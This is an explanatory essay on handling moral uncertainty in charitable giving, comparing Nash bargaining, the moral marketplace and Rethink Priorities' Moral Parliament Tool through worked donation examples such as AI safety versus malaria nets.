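Many donors torn between two causes want to give some money to each. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, James is unsure how to compare relieving poverty with improving animal welfare. If each extra dollar to a cause does as much good as the last, he maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to one cause, except in a tie. Nash bargaining with anti-utopia instead splits the money in proportion to his credences.

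Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't think this counts for much in their rule's favour. Under the rule, James could just as well toss a weighted coin and give all the money to the winner. If he has 60% credence in the theory that favours poverty relief, he could give poverty relief 60% of the money or a 60% chance of all of it, since both have the same average score on each theory. Most people who want to split their donations would prefer splitting to tossing the coin.

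More generally, the rule favors options that score well on average under every theory, even if the result could be disastrous under all of them. This may disappoint someone drawn to bargaining because it seems morally cautious. Greaves adds that people want to hedge just as much when their doubt is factual. Mustafa's doubt about nets and worm treatments was factual, and Nash bargaining between moral theories gives him no reason to split his $1,000.

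The coin is less of a problem for a large funder, because returns usually diminish and both sides then prefer a split to a lottery. With credences of 70% and 30% and anti-utopia as the disagreement point, Nash bargaining selects a split of exactly 70/30 on the curve based on Karnofsky's guess. If the disagreement point is the random dictator instead, the split is about 82/18, because without a deal the larger side already expects 70% of the full benefit and the smaller side only 30%.

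Maximising expected choiceworthiness can also recommend splitting the money when returns diminish, although rarely in proportion to credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suspect that a person who wants to split either believes that returns diminish or is making a mistake. That seems too quick, since she might instead think each moral view deserves a fair share of the money. She could then reasonably reject a coin toss that leaves one view with nothing.

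### One decision or two

The most serious difficulty for Nash bargaining is defining where one decision ends and another begins. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Two Binary Choices, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to work that reduces extinction risk. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in a common-sense theory.

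On total utilitarianism, it is slightly better to kill one than to let two die, and much better to reduce extinction risk than to help the homeless. On the common-sense theory, it is slightly better to help the homeless, but killing is much worse than letting die. The table gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
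| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision with four options, the theories can make a deal. Each gives up 1 point on the issue that matters less to it and gains 19 on the other. With anti-utopia as the disagreement point, both theories start from −10, and reducing extinction risk while letting two die gains 19 for each, a product of 361. Each theory's favorite option gains 20 for that theory and 0 for the other, so its product is 0. Jenny should therefore fund extinction risk reduction and kill nobody.

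If she treats the two choices separately, the theories have nothing to trade. Each choice has two options, the theories disagree about both choices, and she gives them equal credence, so under the rule she tosses a fair coin each time. The average score is then 0 on both theories instead of 9, and she has a one in four chance of killing someone and giving the money to the homeless, which both theories score at −9.

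Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. A "small world" is a model of some of a person's choices, and the "grand world" would include every choice she will ever face. In principle, Jenny should bargain over the grand world, but nobody can plan a whole life in advance. A usable method should give roughly the same advice when someone considers only some of her choices, but Nash bargaining doesn't.

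Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if the theories share a common scale and the issues don't affect each other. If the table's scores are comparable, Jenny can see, without considering the donation, that letting two die is 19 points better on one theory and 1 point worse on the other.

The rescaled version of that method, used for theories without a common scale, doesn't always do so well. If Jenny considers only whether to kill, rescaling gives both theories the same gap between the two options, so they cancel out and the result is a tie. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that Lloyd, one of the three, has argued in unpublished work that this version has its own small-worlds problem. A funder could avoid the tie by rescaling over a much wider set of options, but would then have to decide which options to include.

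### What a funder can decide now

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the size of a decision needn't be arbitrary. A method for handling moral uncertainty is meant to help someone decide what to do, so her options should be the plans she can decide on at that moment. They call this decisionism. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain over both choices together. She can't decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so she doesn't have to bargain over that. They leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on something.

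Decisionism works well within the year for a foundation that sets its budget every January. The board can decide on the whole budget at once, so the theories should bargain over all of it. Because the scope of the bargain depends on what the board could decide, not on what it usually decides, a chair can't weaken a minority theory by putting one grant at a time on the agenda. The moral parliament has no such protection against whoever controls its agenda.

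Deals across years are harder. Suppose a foundation makes one large grant a year and has equal credence in two moral theories, one that counts all future lives and one that counts only people alive now. In the first year, an outstanding AI safety project is available, and the choice of grant matters 10 points under the first theory and 1 point under the second. In the second year, an outstanding vaccine campaign is available, and the choice matters 1 point under the first theory and 10 points under the second.

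If the board bargains separately each year, it tosses a coin each time, and each theory's expected total over the two years is 5.5 points. If it can bargain over a two-year plan, the outcome is to fund AI safety in the first year and the vaccines in the second, which gives each theory 10 points.

But by the second January, the AI grant has been made and the board can only decide about the current year. If it applies decisionism afresh, it must toss a coin. The first theory's expected total over the two years is then 10.5 points and the second's is only 5, which is less than it would have been without a deal. If the second theory's representative could foresee this, she would refuse the deal, and both theories would go back to 5.5.

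A foundation can avoid this by signing a binding contract for the vaccine campaign in the first year, or by treating old bargains as commitments. The first solution fits decisionism, because a funder that can bind itself has more options than one that can't. The second needs a further principle to explain why the board should keep a promise between two imaginary bargainers. The "fairness agreements" that Open Philanthropy found hard to identify need the same principle. Decisionism therefore works well for an annual budget but not for the long-term deals that could be among the most valuable to a funder with changing opportunities.

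In the 2024 version of their paper, published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that Nash bargaining is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than maximising expected choiceworthiness. In their 2019 draft, they had tentatively judged it inferior to at least one version of that method, because of the coin toss and the small-worlds problem. They considered resistance to fanaticism the most plausible reason to disagree. The later verdict seems fairer if the theories have no common scale, since the rescaled version of expected choiceworthiness can leave Jenny with a tie where the bargaining solution is to toss a coin. If the theories do have a common scale, bargaining discards information about how much is at stake, and a funder would need a strong aversion to fanaticism to prefer it.

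## The moral marketplace: each theory owns a share of the money

In Kaczmarek and colleagues' version of bargaining, the moral marketplace, a funder imagines a representative for each moral theory and gives each representative a share of the money equal to the funder's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or sign contracts with each other. Since nobody has to sign, they agree only to contracts that benefit every side. If no such contract exists, the funder splits the money in proportion to credence.

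The proposal grew out of two 2022 papers written for the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies wellbeing. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) sketches the bargaining informally through everyday examples, and *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd, 2022) builds an economic model of it.

### A donation with nothing to trade

In an example called Torn Up, Jane is giving away her fortune. Under one moral theory she should pay for deworming pills for children in distant countries, and under another she should support soup kitchens in her home town. Suppose she has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, and that under each theory a dollar for its preferred charity does five times as much good as a dollar for the other. Neither theory's representative wants anything the other can offer, so Jane gives 60% of the money to deworming and 40% to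 soup kitchens.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives a different answer. If *d* is the percentage of the money that goes to deworming, the two theories score the donation at 5*d* + (100 − *d*) = 100 + 4*d* and *d* + 5 × (100 − *d*) = 500 − 4*d*. The average, weighted by credence, is

0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*.

Each dollar moved to deworming raises the average, so under the averaging rule deworming should get everything. The average is then 340, compared with 308 for the 60/40 split. But if Jane's credence in the first theory fell from 51% to 49%, the averaging rule would move her entire fortune to the soup kitchens, while the marketplace would move 2% of it.

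In Plant's AI example, a donor has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, under which she should reduce existential risks such as unsafe AI, and 40% in a view that puts helping the global poor first. Under the utilitarian theory, work on existential risk is hundreds of times more cost-effective than poverty relief, but the marketplace still splits the money 60/40.

Nash bargaining with a random dictator as the disagreement point can also produce a proportional split, but whether it does depends on each theory's attitude to risk. Lloyd gives an example in which the theory with 60% credence is risk-averse and the other is risk-neutral. The risk-averse theory gets only about half the money, because its representative will accept less to avoid the chance of getting nothing. In the marketplace, that representative already owns 60% of the money, so it doesn't face that risk.

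### When the grants cancel out

A proportional split can go badly wrong if the two theories pull in opposite directions. In Procreation, another of the examples from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong even if they would be happy. She can fund a fertility programme that leads to two extra births, a contraception programme that leads to two fewer, or malaria nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the scores are:

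- Total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- Anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

Half for fertility and half for contraception scores 0 on both theories, the same as if Jane had thrown the money away. Giving everything to nets scores 3 on both. The representatives still need a contract to get there, as the scores for each combination show (utilitarian first):

| | Anti-natalist share goes to contraception | Anti-natalist share goes to nets |
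|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian share goes to fertility | 0, 0 | 6.5, −3.5 |
| Utilitarian share goes to nets | −3.5, 6.5 | 3, 3 |

Each representative does better by funding her own cause, whatever the other does, so without a contract they waste all the money. With a contract, the money goes to the nets under the Nash rule. The two scores always add up to 6*m*, so their product can't exceed 3 × 3, and it equals 3 × 3 only when the nets get all the money.

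Bargaining leads Jane back to a project that a unanimity screen would also approve. If the other two programmes cancel each other completely, the nets would win even with a score of 0.1 instead of 3, because splitting the money evenly between those programmes would achieve nothing. But if a dollar for one programme undid only 40% of the good done by a dollar for the other, the even split would score 3 on both theories and tie with the nets. If it undid less than that, splitting would be better. A foundation that funded a campaign to pause AI and a campaign against the pause would probably waste most of its money, but one that funded the pause campaign and malaria nets would not.

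Credences also affect whether the theories' representatives will compromise. Plant points out that a representative with £1,000 may refuse to compromise with one who has £1, since she loses little by letting the other slightly counteract her work. In Procreation, the utilitarian representative would refuse to put everything into nets if she owned more than 65% of the money. But the representatives could compromise on part of the money. On Jane's numbers, both would gain if each moved £1 to nets. If Jane's credences were 90% and 10%, the Nash rule would give 78% of her money to fertility, 22% to nets and nothing to contraception.

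The anti-natalist score would then be about −7.1, which is better than the −8 without a contract but much worse than if Jane kept her money. A unanimity screen would have blocked the fertility grant, whereas the marketplace only guarantees that each representative prefers the result to the proportional split.

Lloyd uses a different rule for choosing contracts, because Nash's rule excludes theories that don't handle risk by averaging. His rule uses only each representative's ranking of the possible contracts. It finds the lowest rank that any representative gives each contract, then picks the contract for which that rank is highest. Suppose three representatives rank three contracts, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z. The rule selects Y because it is the only contract that nobody ranks last. In an example similar to Procreation, the rule also puts all the money into the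 compromise.

### Trading staff time for money

Lloyd also lets representatives own things other than money, such as working hours. In one example, Kathleen is choosing a career and deciding where to donate. The world most needs her research on climate change according to one theory, and her donations to global health according to the other. The global health representative can trade some of her share of Kathleen's working hours for the climate representative's money. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research and gives all her donations to global health. Plant adds that splitting a career rarely works well, so a person might specialise entirely in one cause and donate much more to the other.

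A foundation whose AI team is short of staff, like Coefficient Giving's, could make the same trade. A global health representative could give AI safety some of its grantmakers' hours in return for a larger budget. Global health would then get more than its proportional share of the money, even though the funder's credences hadn't changed.

### Choices that can't be divided

Some resources shouldn't be split even when they can be. In the thought experiment Mining Safari, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Using your bricks to block one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Splitting the bricks between the shafts kills them all, and blocking neither shaft saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. You have equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe, and Shelly Kagan's, on which we assume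 for this example that it counts a quarter as much.

Kaczmarek and colleagues handle such cases by giving each representative a lottery ticket instead of a share of the bricks. The winner decides what to do, and each representative's chance of winning equals your credence in her theory. Before the draw, the representatives can sign contracts with each other. If she won, Singer's representative would save the canaries, and Kagan's would save the giraffes, so without a contract they expect 15 and 7.5 points respectively. If they agree to block neither shaft, they get 16 and 8 for certain, so they sign that contract and the draw becomes unnecessary.

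No contract is possible when someone has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley and 90% credence that she shouldn't. If she follows the lottery, she has a 10% chance of killing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which she takes whichever action is most likely to win the lottery. She then leaves the man alone, but a minority view with nothing to trade has no influence, just as in Bostrom's parliament.

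When a funder has several indivisible grants to make, the advice depends on whether it considers them together. Suppose it has 60% credence in theory A and 40% in theory B, and must give $20 million as two grants of $10 million because neither theory's cause can use less. Lloyd would hold a separate draw for each grant. There is a 48% chance that each theory wins one, a 36% chance that A wins both and a 16% chance that B does. If the funder acts on the most likely overall result, each cause gets $10 million. If it acts on the most likely winner of each draw, A gets all $20 million. Decisionism favours the first approach, because the funder can decide on both grants at once. With more and smaller grants, the separate draws come closer to a proportional split.

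### A theory with nothing to offer

George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car, and the Against Malaria Foundation asks him for it. He mostly believes a common-sense morality that permits him to donate or buy the car, but he has some credence in Singer's view that he must donate. Singer's representative badly wants the rest of the money but has nothing to offer for it, while the common-sense representative doesn't mind where it goes.

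Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may give everything, or give only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view and spend the rest on the car. If his credence is 10%, he must give at least 10% of the money. By MacAskill and colleagues' rough weighing of the stakes, he should give the full amount at that credence, so the marketplace is much less demanding.

The marketplace also leaves much undecided. Suppose a foundation has 30% credence in a theory that favours AI safety, 20% in one that favours malaria nets, and 50% in a common-sense theory on which both are admirable but neither is required. AI safety could then get anything from 30% to 80% of the budget. Dividing the common-sense theory's half 60/40, to match the ratio of the other two credences, seems reasonable, but the marketplace doesn't require it.

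### Why credence should confer ownership

Lloyd argues that moral uncertainty resembles the economic problem of scarcity. If Jane had unlimited money, she could fund deworming and soup kitchens as fully as either theory recommended. Societies deal with scarcity by assigning property and letting people trade, which under ideal conditions leaves all traders better off. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that someone unsure about morality should seek a good compromise between theories rather than the best gamble on which one is true.

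The market analogy supports trade between theories better than it supports their initial shares. Trade can benefit both sides even when one starts with much more, so its benefits don't show that each theory's share should match our credence in it. Property also protects people, who can be wronged when someone takes what is theirs, but ignoring a moral theory doesn't wrong it. If the theory is false, it is hard to see why it should get any money.

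Lloyd mentions a worrying parallel from personal finance. Savers whose provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, while similar savers offered one bond fund and four stock funds often put four-fifths into stocks. This looks like a mistake, and splitting donations by credence might be a similar one. He replies that his intuition about donations holds up much better on reflection, but this won't persuade anyone who doesn't share that intuition.

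Plant tries to draw out the intuition with two choices. In one, a person can save a life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the other, she can save a life for certain or convert someone to a religion that she thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and that values a conversion as much as a billion lives. He thinks it is reasonable to gamble on saving the billion but not to convert the person, although averaging treats the two gambles alike. Many people will agree. Their judgment is a reason to limit the influence of very improbable moral theories, but it doesn't show that a theory with 60% credence should own exactly 60% of the money.

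The marketplace divides money only between moral theories. Lloyd gives every theory's representative the funder's own beliefs about how the world may turn out. A funder who is unsure whether transformative AI will arrive in 2028 or 2045 doesn't give each date a budget, because each representative considers both. Coefficient Giving's worldviews combine moral views with views about evidence, so dividing money between them is at best a loose application of the marketplace.

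### Paying a theory not to do harm

Each representative can spend her theory's share in ways that the others hate. If a funder has a $50 million budget and 2% credence in a theory that favours building AI as fast as possible, that theory's representative gets $1 million, which she might spend on lobbying against safety rules. The other representatives could block this under a unanimity screen, but in the marketplace they have to pay her to stop.

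A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post of *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* asked whether a theory should instead compensate the others for harm its projects do by their standards. The paper's author cited the Coase theorem and replied that the marketplace already takes such harm into account. A representative who goes ahead with a harmful project gives up the money she could have earned by stopping, so the harm affects her decision. The commenter answered that this is like paying polluters not to pollute, and that the harmed theory may not be able to afford it. A representative might also threaten harm she had no wish to do, just to collect a payment. The commenter suggested letting a very large majority forbid such projects, which would bring back a limited veto.

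### Shares from one year to the next

Contracts can cover several years, but the foundation in the earlier two-year example no longer had a reason to fund the vaccines once it had made the AI grant. Lloyd's solution is for the funder to replay all its past decisions each time it makes a new one, as if it had always had its present credences and evidence, and then follow whatever contracts the representatives would have signed. The replay includes the deal to fund AI safety first and vaccines second, so the foundation must now fund the vaccines unless its credences have changed. If it has largely abandoned the theory that favours vaccines, that theory loses most of its claim to the money, because Lloyd doesn't want a funder to be ruled by the "dead hand" of its past beliefs.

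However, replaying the past with present evidence makes insurance almost worthless. In another of his examples, there is a 20% chance that more money will arrive later, and one theory has much to lose if the other controls half of it. Its representative gives up all her influence over the present money in return for control of about 75 of the later 100 units, 25 more than her default half. If the money does arrive, the replay treats its arrival as certain from the start. On those terms she would have got only about 55 units, so she receives 5 extra units instead of 25. The same rule would cancel the "fairness agreements" that Open Philanthropy used to support more spending on AI risk. Once the funder knows that the risk is high, the replay assumes the near-termist representative knew it too, and with that knowledge she would never have agreed to contribute more if the risk turned out high.

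Savings raise another difficulty. Suppose two theories each own half of a $100 million annual budget, and one saves its $50 million while the other spends. Next year the foundation has $150 million. If it divides all of this by credence, each theory gets $75 million, so $25 million of the saver's money goes to the spender. Separate accounts would prevent that, but then a theory that the funder has almost abandoned could keep a large balance. One proposal in the forum discussion of *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* is to adjust each account by the change in credence. But a theory that had spent its account down to 5% of the foundation's money would end up in debt if its credence fell from 40% to 30%, even though it would still be fairly credible.

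Each representative's share of the money depends on the funder's credence in her theory, so representatives also care about what the funder learns. Plant worries that a representative who expects to lose credence will oppose spending money on moral philosophy. Lloyd answers that each representative is certain of her own theory and so expects further study to prove her right. They would all pay for the research, though most would be wrong about its results.

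### Splitting and merging theories

One advantage of making shares proportional to credence, rather than using another formula, is that splitting a theory into versions doesn't change its total share. If shares were proportional to the square of credence, theories with 60% and 40% credence would get about 69% and 31% of the money. Splitting the larger theory into two versions with 30% credence each would cut their combined share to about 53%. With shares proportional to credence, it would stay at 60%.

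The contracts are less stable, because they can change when a theory is split into versions. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original rule, which multiplies the gains without using credences as exponents, a difference they call unimportant for their purposes. In Procreation, if Jane divides utilitarianism into ten identical versions with 5% credence each, the product counts the utilitarian gain ten times and the anti-natalist gain once. The best contract then gives 17% of the money to fertility and only 83% to nets, although Jane's moral beliefs haven't changed.

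Using credences as exponents would fix this, but it would also count credence twice, first in the shares and then in the terms of trade. With credences of 90% and 10%, fertility would get 83% instead of 78%.

Merging theories is harmless only if they agree. If a funder puts a suffering-focused theory with 10% credence into a long-termist bucket with a larger theory, their combined share stays the same, but the smaller theory's representative may lose control of a tenth of the budget.

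### A small share for a view with high stakes

Someone with only 1% credence that AI safety has astronomical stakes may find it absurd to give it just 1% of the money. Plant offers the partial consolation that, under the marketplace, everyone with any credence in long-termism must spend something on it, and a funder who is nearly certain of it can still spend nearly everything on it. But a high-stakes theory concerned only with this one budget has nothing to trade for a larger share.

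A participant in the forum discussion thought a theory should sometimes give up money without getting anything in return, when far more is at stake according to another theory. The marketplace allows such gifts only if the giver is indifferent. A theory's share would stay the same even if the theory were replaced by a version on which everything mattered a hundred times more.

Lloyd defends this by denying that anyone can compare stakes across moral theories, even between two versions of utilitarianism that differ only on whether animals count. MacAskill and colleagues think it obvious that saving a human life matters equally on both. Lloyd replies that one could just as well say it matters more on the humans-only version, where animals can never outweigh people.

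That is hard to accept. Someone who becomes convinced that fish can suffer usually cares as much about her neighbours as before, and it is more natural to say that she now sees more at stake when she orders dinner. A funder who came to believe that future lives count would likewise see more at stake in AI safety without valuing malaria nets any less, so ignoring the difference in stakes throws away information. Lloyd leaves open whether a modified marketplace could account for it. But a funder who gave larger shares to theories with higher stakes would need an exchange rate between them, and with a large enough estimate of the future population, the 1% view could again receive almost the whole budget.

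## Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool

In July 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, software that lets anyone set up a moral parliament and see how it would divide a budget. Users choose worldviews, give each one delegates in proportion to their credence in it, and pick the charitable projects that could receive money. They then select a method for settling the delegates' disagreements. Users can run the same delegates and projects through every method to see how much the result depends on the method.

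### Scoring a project

A worldview in the tool is narrower than one of Coefficient Giving's, because it contains no factual beliefs. Those belong to the descriptions of the projects. Rethink Priorities defines a worldview by its position on five questions:

- Which creatures matter, and how much?
- Do future people count as much as people alive now?
- Is creating good things as important as preventing bad ones?
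- What makes an outcome valuable: pleasure, flourishing, justice or some mixture?
- How much risk is acceptable?

Most of the answers are numbers from 0 (no importance) to 1 (full importance). The tool's Kantian, for example, gives humans full weight and animals none, cares about justice but not pleasure, and strongly dislikes risk.

Each project has a scale, which is the value it would create if it succeeded and all its effects counted fully. The tool multiplies the scale by the share of the benefits that count under a given worldview, then adjusts for the chances that the project fails, does far better than expected or backfires.

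Suppose an AI safety project has a scale of 1,000 and a 1% chance of success, and 10% of its benefits go to people alive now. Under a risk-neutral worldview that gives everyone equal weight, its score is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If only people alive now count, the score is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. A 0.5% chance of doing equally great harm would halve both scores, and risk aversion would lower them further.

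The tool comes with 19 hypothetical projects, including an AI project, a pandemic project and the Cassandra Fund, which campaigns to warn the public about existential threats and get safety laws passed. The Cassandra Fund's scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of a shrimp welfare project. Such projects fare best under worldviews that give future people full moral weight and accept a low chance of success.

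Rethink Priorities admits that these scales are very uncertain. The value of preventing extinction depends on how long and how happy the future would be, and on how much credit one campaign deserves. The staff chose the default scales partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order, so a default run can't show that a total utilitarian ought to prefer AI safety to tuberculosis treatment. It can still show how the results for a given set of preferences change with the method used.

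### Eight ways to combine the scores

| Kind | Method | How it divides the money |
|---|---|---|
| One worldview decides | Favourite theory | The worldview with the most delegates gets its ideal budget |
| Welfare functions | Maximising expected choiceworthiness | The budget with the highest average score wins |
| | Maximin | Each budget is judged by its lowest score on any worldview, and the highest of these wins |
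| Voting | Approval | Delegates approve every budget worth at least 80% as much to them as their ideal one, and the most approvals win |
| | Ranked choice | Delegates rank single projects, and the one with the fewest first-choice votes drops out until one has a majority |
| | Borda count | A project gains a point for each project a delegate ranks below it and loses one for each ranked above |
| Bargaining | Moral marketplace | Each worldview spends its own share |
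| | Nash bargaining | The worldviews start from the marketplace result and look for deals that benefit them all |

Rethink Priorities calls the voting and bargaining methods democratic because the delegates act for themselves. Under the other methods, a single decision-maker weighs the worldviews or picks one.

By default, the good a project does grows with the square root of its funding, so four times the money does twice as much good. Each worldview's ideal budget therefore divides money among projects in proportion to the squares of their scores. If a worldview's scores are 10 for AI safety and 1 for malaria nets, AI safety gets 100/101 of the money, or about 99%. This is why a budget based only on the favourite theory can still include several projects.

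To see how the methods react to credences, suppose a second worldview scores AI safety at 1 and nets at 2, on the same scale. Its ideal budget gives AI safety 20%. The table shows AI safety's share of the budget as the first worldview's credence falls from 60% to 40%:

| Method | First worldview has 60% | First worldview has 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | 99% | 20% |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | 95% | 89% |
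| Maximin | 20% | 20% |
| Approval | Anything from 54% to 80% | Anything from 54% to 80% |
| Ranked choice or Borda count | 100% | 0% |
| Marketplace or Nash bargaining | 67% | 52% |

The average barely moves because the first worldview's score for AI safety is so much larger than any other number. The approval voting result doesn't change at all, since both groups of delegates approve the same range of budgets. Maximin doesn't use credence. It selects the second worldview's ideal budget because that worldview's scores are lower, and would do so even if the user had only 1% credence in it. Of all the tool's methods, maximin comes closest to a unanimity screen, because one very improbable worldview under which a grant is horrific can keep that grant from winning.

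The list of projects can matter as much as the credences. With the 60/40 parliament, AI safety wins the Borda count by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per delegate. Adding a second malaria programme that everyone considers slightly worse than the first changes the result. The larger group ranks the new programme last, and the smaller group ranks it second, ahead of AI safety. AI safety now gets (0.6 × 2) − (0.4 × 2) = 0.4 points and the original nets get 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the nets win because of a project that nobody ranks first. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* warns that small changes to the set of projects can radically change the results.

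### Multiplying the future by ten

In one published run, Rethink Priorities gives every worldview equal representation and compares the Cassandra Fund with some of the other projects. With the default settings, the fund does badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. It doesn't rank first under any worldview, and ranks sixth even under total utilitarianism. When Rethink Priorities increases the fund's scale tenfold, many more worldviews strongly favour it, and it does well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but still not under approval voting.

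The square-root rule helps explain the difference. When the tool averages scores, a project whose average score rises tenfold gets 100 times as much money relative to the others. A project that previously received $1 for every $10 that went to shrimp would now receive $100 for every $10.

Under the bargaining methods, a larger scale helps a project mainly by changing which project ranks first under each worldview. Once nearly all of a worldview's share goes to one project, raising that project's score further has almost no effect. In the 60/40 example, raising the first worldview's score for AI safety from 10 to 100 increases AI safety's share only from 67% to 68%. The Cassandra Fund could gain much more because it did not initially rank first under any worldview.

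Approval voting penalises delegates who care about only one project. Such a delegate approves a budget only if that project gets at least 64% of the money, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. Two such delegates with different favourites can therefore never approve the same budget. Increasing the Cassandra Fund's scale makes its supporters more demanding without winning over delegates who give future people no weight.

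Rethink Priorities writes that making the future more valuable would not change how projects rate on a worldview that counts only people alive now. That is right in principle, but the tool can easily give a different result. In the earlier example, raising the AI project's scale from 1,000 to 10,000 also raises its score on the present-people worldview from 1 to 10, although nobody alive now gains anything. To avoid this, the user must also cut the share of benefits going to people alive now from 10% to about 1%.

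Besides scale, the guesses about a project's chances of succeeding or backfiring also influence the results. If the Cassandra Fund can't backfire and has a 10% chance of success, it ranks first under roughly half the worldviews, even with a fairly modest scale. Rethink Priorities concludes that factual uncertainty matters at least as much as moral uncertainty for the worldviews popular among effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good).

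### A parliament of effective altruists

Another run is meant to represent the whole effective altruism community. In a 2019 survey, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other views that judge actions by their consequences, 8% with virtue ethics, 3.5% with duty-based ethics and 9.5% with something else. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which values preventing suffering but not creating happiness.

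Rethink Priorities gave two-thirds of the seats to utilitarian worldviews, and a quarter of those to negative utilitarians. The largest groups count present and future individuals equally. It gave many of the remaining seats to egalitarianism, to represent people who focus mainly on animals. This allocation only loosely reflects the survey, since people can work on animal welfare for utilitarian reasons, and respondents reported which view they identified with most, not how uncertain they were.

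The delegates chose between three projects for people in need (tuberculosis treatment, cash transfers and just treatment of humans), three for animals (legal work for chickens, shrimp welfare and happier farm animals) and three against catastrophic risks (the Cassandra Fund, pandemics and AI). The results differ greatly:

| Method | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Mostly to catastrophic risks |
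| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | To AI and shrimp |
| Ranked choice | All to shrimp |
| Approval | Across all three areas, with surprisingly little for standard global health projects |
| Marketplace and Nash bargaining | Across the widest range of projects |

AI does well under the first two methods because the largest worldviews give weight to scale and don't discount the future. Shrimp welfare also does well under expected choiceworthiness because the numbers at stake are enormous if shrimp matter. Ranked choice has to give everything to one project, and shrimp welfare wins. Rethink Priorities attributes this to the method favouring options that many worldviews rank highly. Shrimp welfare must also have had enough first-choice support to survive the early rounds, because ranked choice eliminates an option that nobody ranks first, even if every voter ranks it second.

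Diminishing returns explain some of the spreading, but Rethink Priorities reports the same general pattern without them. So for anyone who shares this parliament's credences, the choice of method may affect AI safety's budget more than further thought about ethics would. Rethink Priorities does not say how to choose a method, and admits that users who are uncertain about worldviews end up uncertain about methods too.

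Some users doubt that they have any moral uncertainty to resolve. One wrote that he strongly endorsed total hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only total pleasure minus total pain matters, and so should fund whatever was most cost-effective. The team replied that the tool offers no guidance to someone who is completely certain about the relevant questions. It added that such certainty may not be justified, and that he might still use the tool when coordinating with people who disagree. Another user thought the team was underselling the idea, and the team agreed. This user argued that if there are no moral facts, someone could know every relevant argument and still feel torn, and that a parliament could help that person too.

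### Why the delegates rarely make deals

Nash bargaining and the marketplace gave very similar results for the effective altruists because the delegates found few deals. Suppose two delegates have $100 each and different favourite projects. Ignoring diminishing returns, spending their combined $200 on a third project helps both only if each considers it more than half as good as her favourite. Rethink Priorities thinks few projects pass that test for people torn between animals, present humans and future generations. Pandemic prevention might, since it protects both present and future people.

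Delegates can also gain from a deal if their favourite projects cancel each other out, as in Procreation. This may be uncommon too, since spending on malaria prevention, for example, doesn't make AI more dangerous. But Rethink Priorities gives some possible conflicts, such as that work on aligned AI might have bad consequences for animals.

Deals that depend on future events, like those Open Philanthropy considered, are more promising. If long-termist delegates expect rapid AI progress and common-sense delegates don't, they could agree on a wager that favours long-termist causes now and global health later if the progress doesn't happen. Loans could help if one worldview's best project is urgent and another's can wait. Rethink Priorities expects wagers to be among the most common deals in real moral bargaining, but its tool can't model deals over time. The near-identical results of the tool's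 two bargaining methods therefore don't show that bargaining would add little for an actual foundation.

In a footnote, Rethink Priorities also says that Nash bargaining has the problem of comparing scores across theories. That seems mistaken, since the Nash solution is scale invariant.

### New parliaments

The team later changed the software to let users replace all the worldviews and projects by editing a spreadsheet. It has built separate versions for dividing money among GiveWell's charities, kinds of farmed animals, healthcare programmes, and ways of growing the effective altruism movement. The GiveWell version lets users add animal welfare, which GiveWell doesn't count. The team describes the movement-building version as more speculative and mainly a template.

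A donor who has already settled on animal welfare still has to choose a method, because the farmed-animal parliament again gives different results under different methods. With equal representation for each worldview, bargaining moves the money that would have gone to fish to the other three groups of animals. Approval voting has a similar result, but maximin gives everything to chickens, and ranked choice and the Borda count both pick shrimp.

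The healthcare version applies the same worldviews to three different sets of projects. Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues present it as a way to support democratic decisions in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. Rethink Priorities' *Navigating bioethical disagreements* explains that the tool's projects are hypothetical and roughly equal in scale, so that differences in the results come from moral views. This design works well for finding out where people disagree, but it would be a poor way to set a health budget because real programmes differ enormously in how much they achieve.

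### Real money

In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations between existing funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. It handles moral uncertainty as the Moral Parliament Tool does, but uses real estimates of what the funds achieve. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000. A companion tool called Donor Compass turns a donor's answers to a short quiz into a personal allocation.

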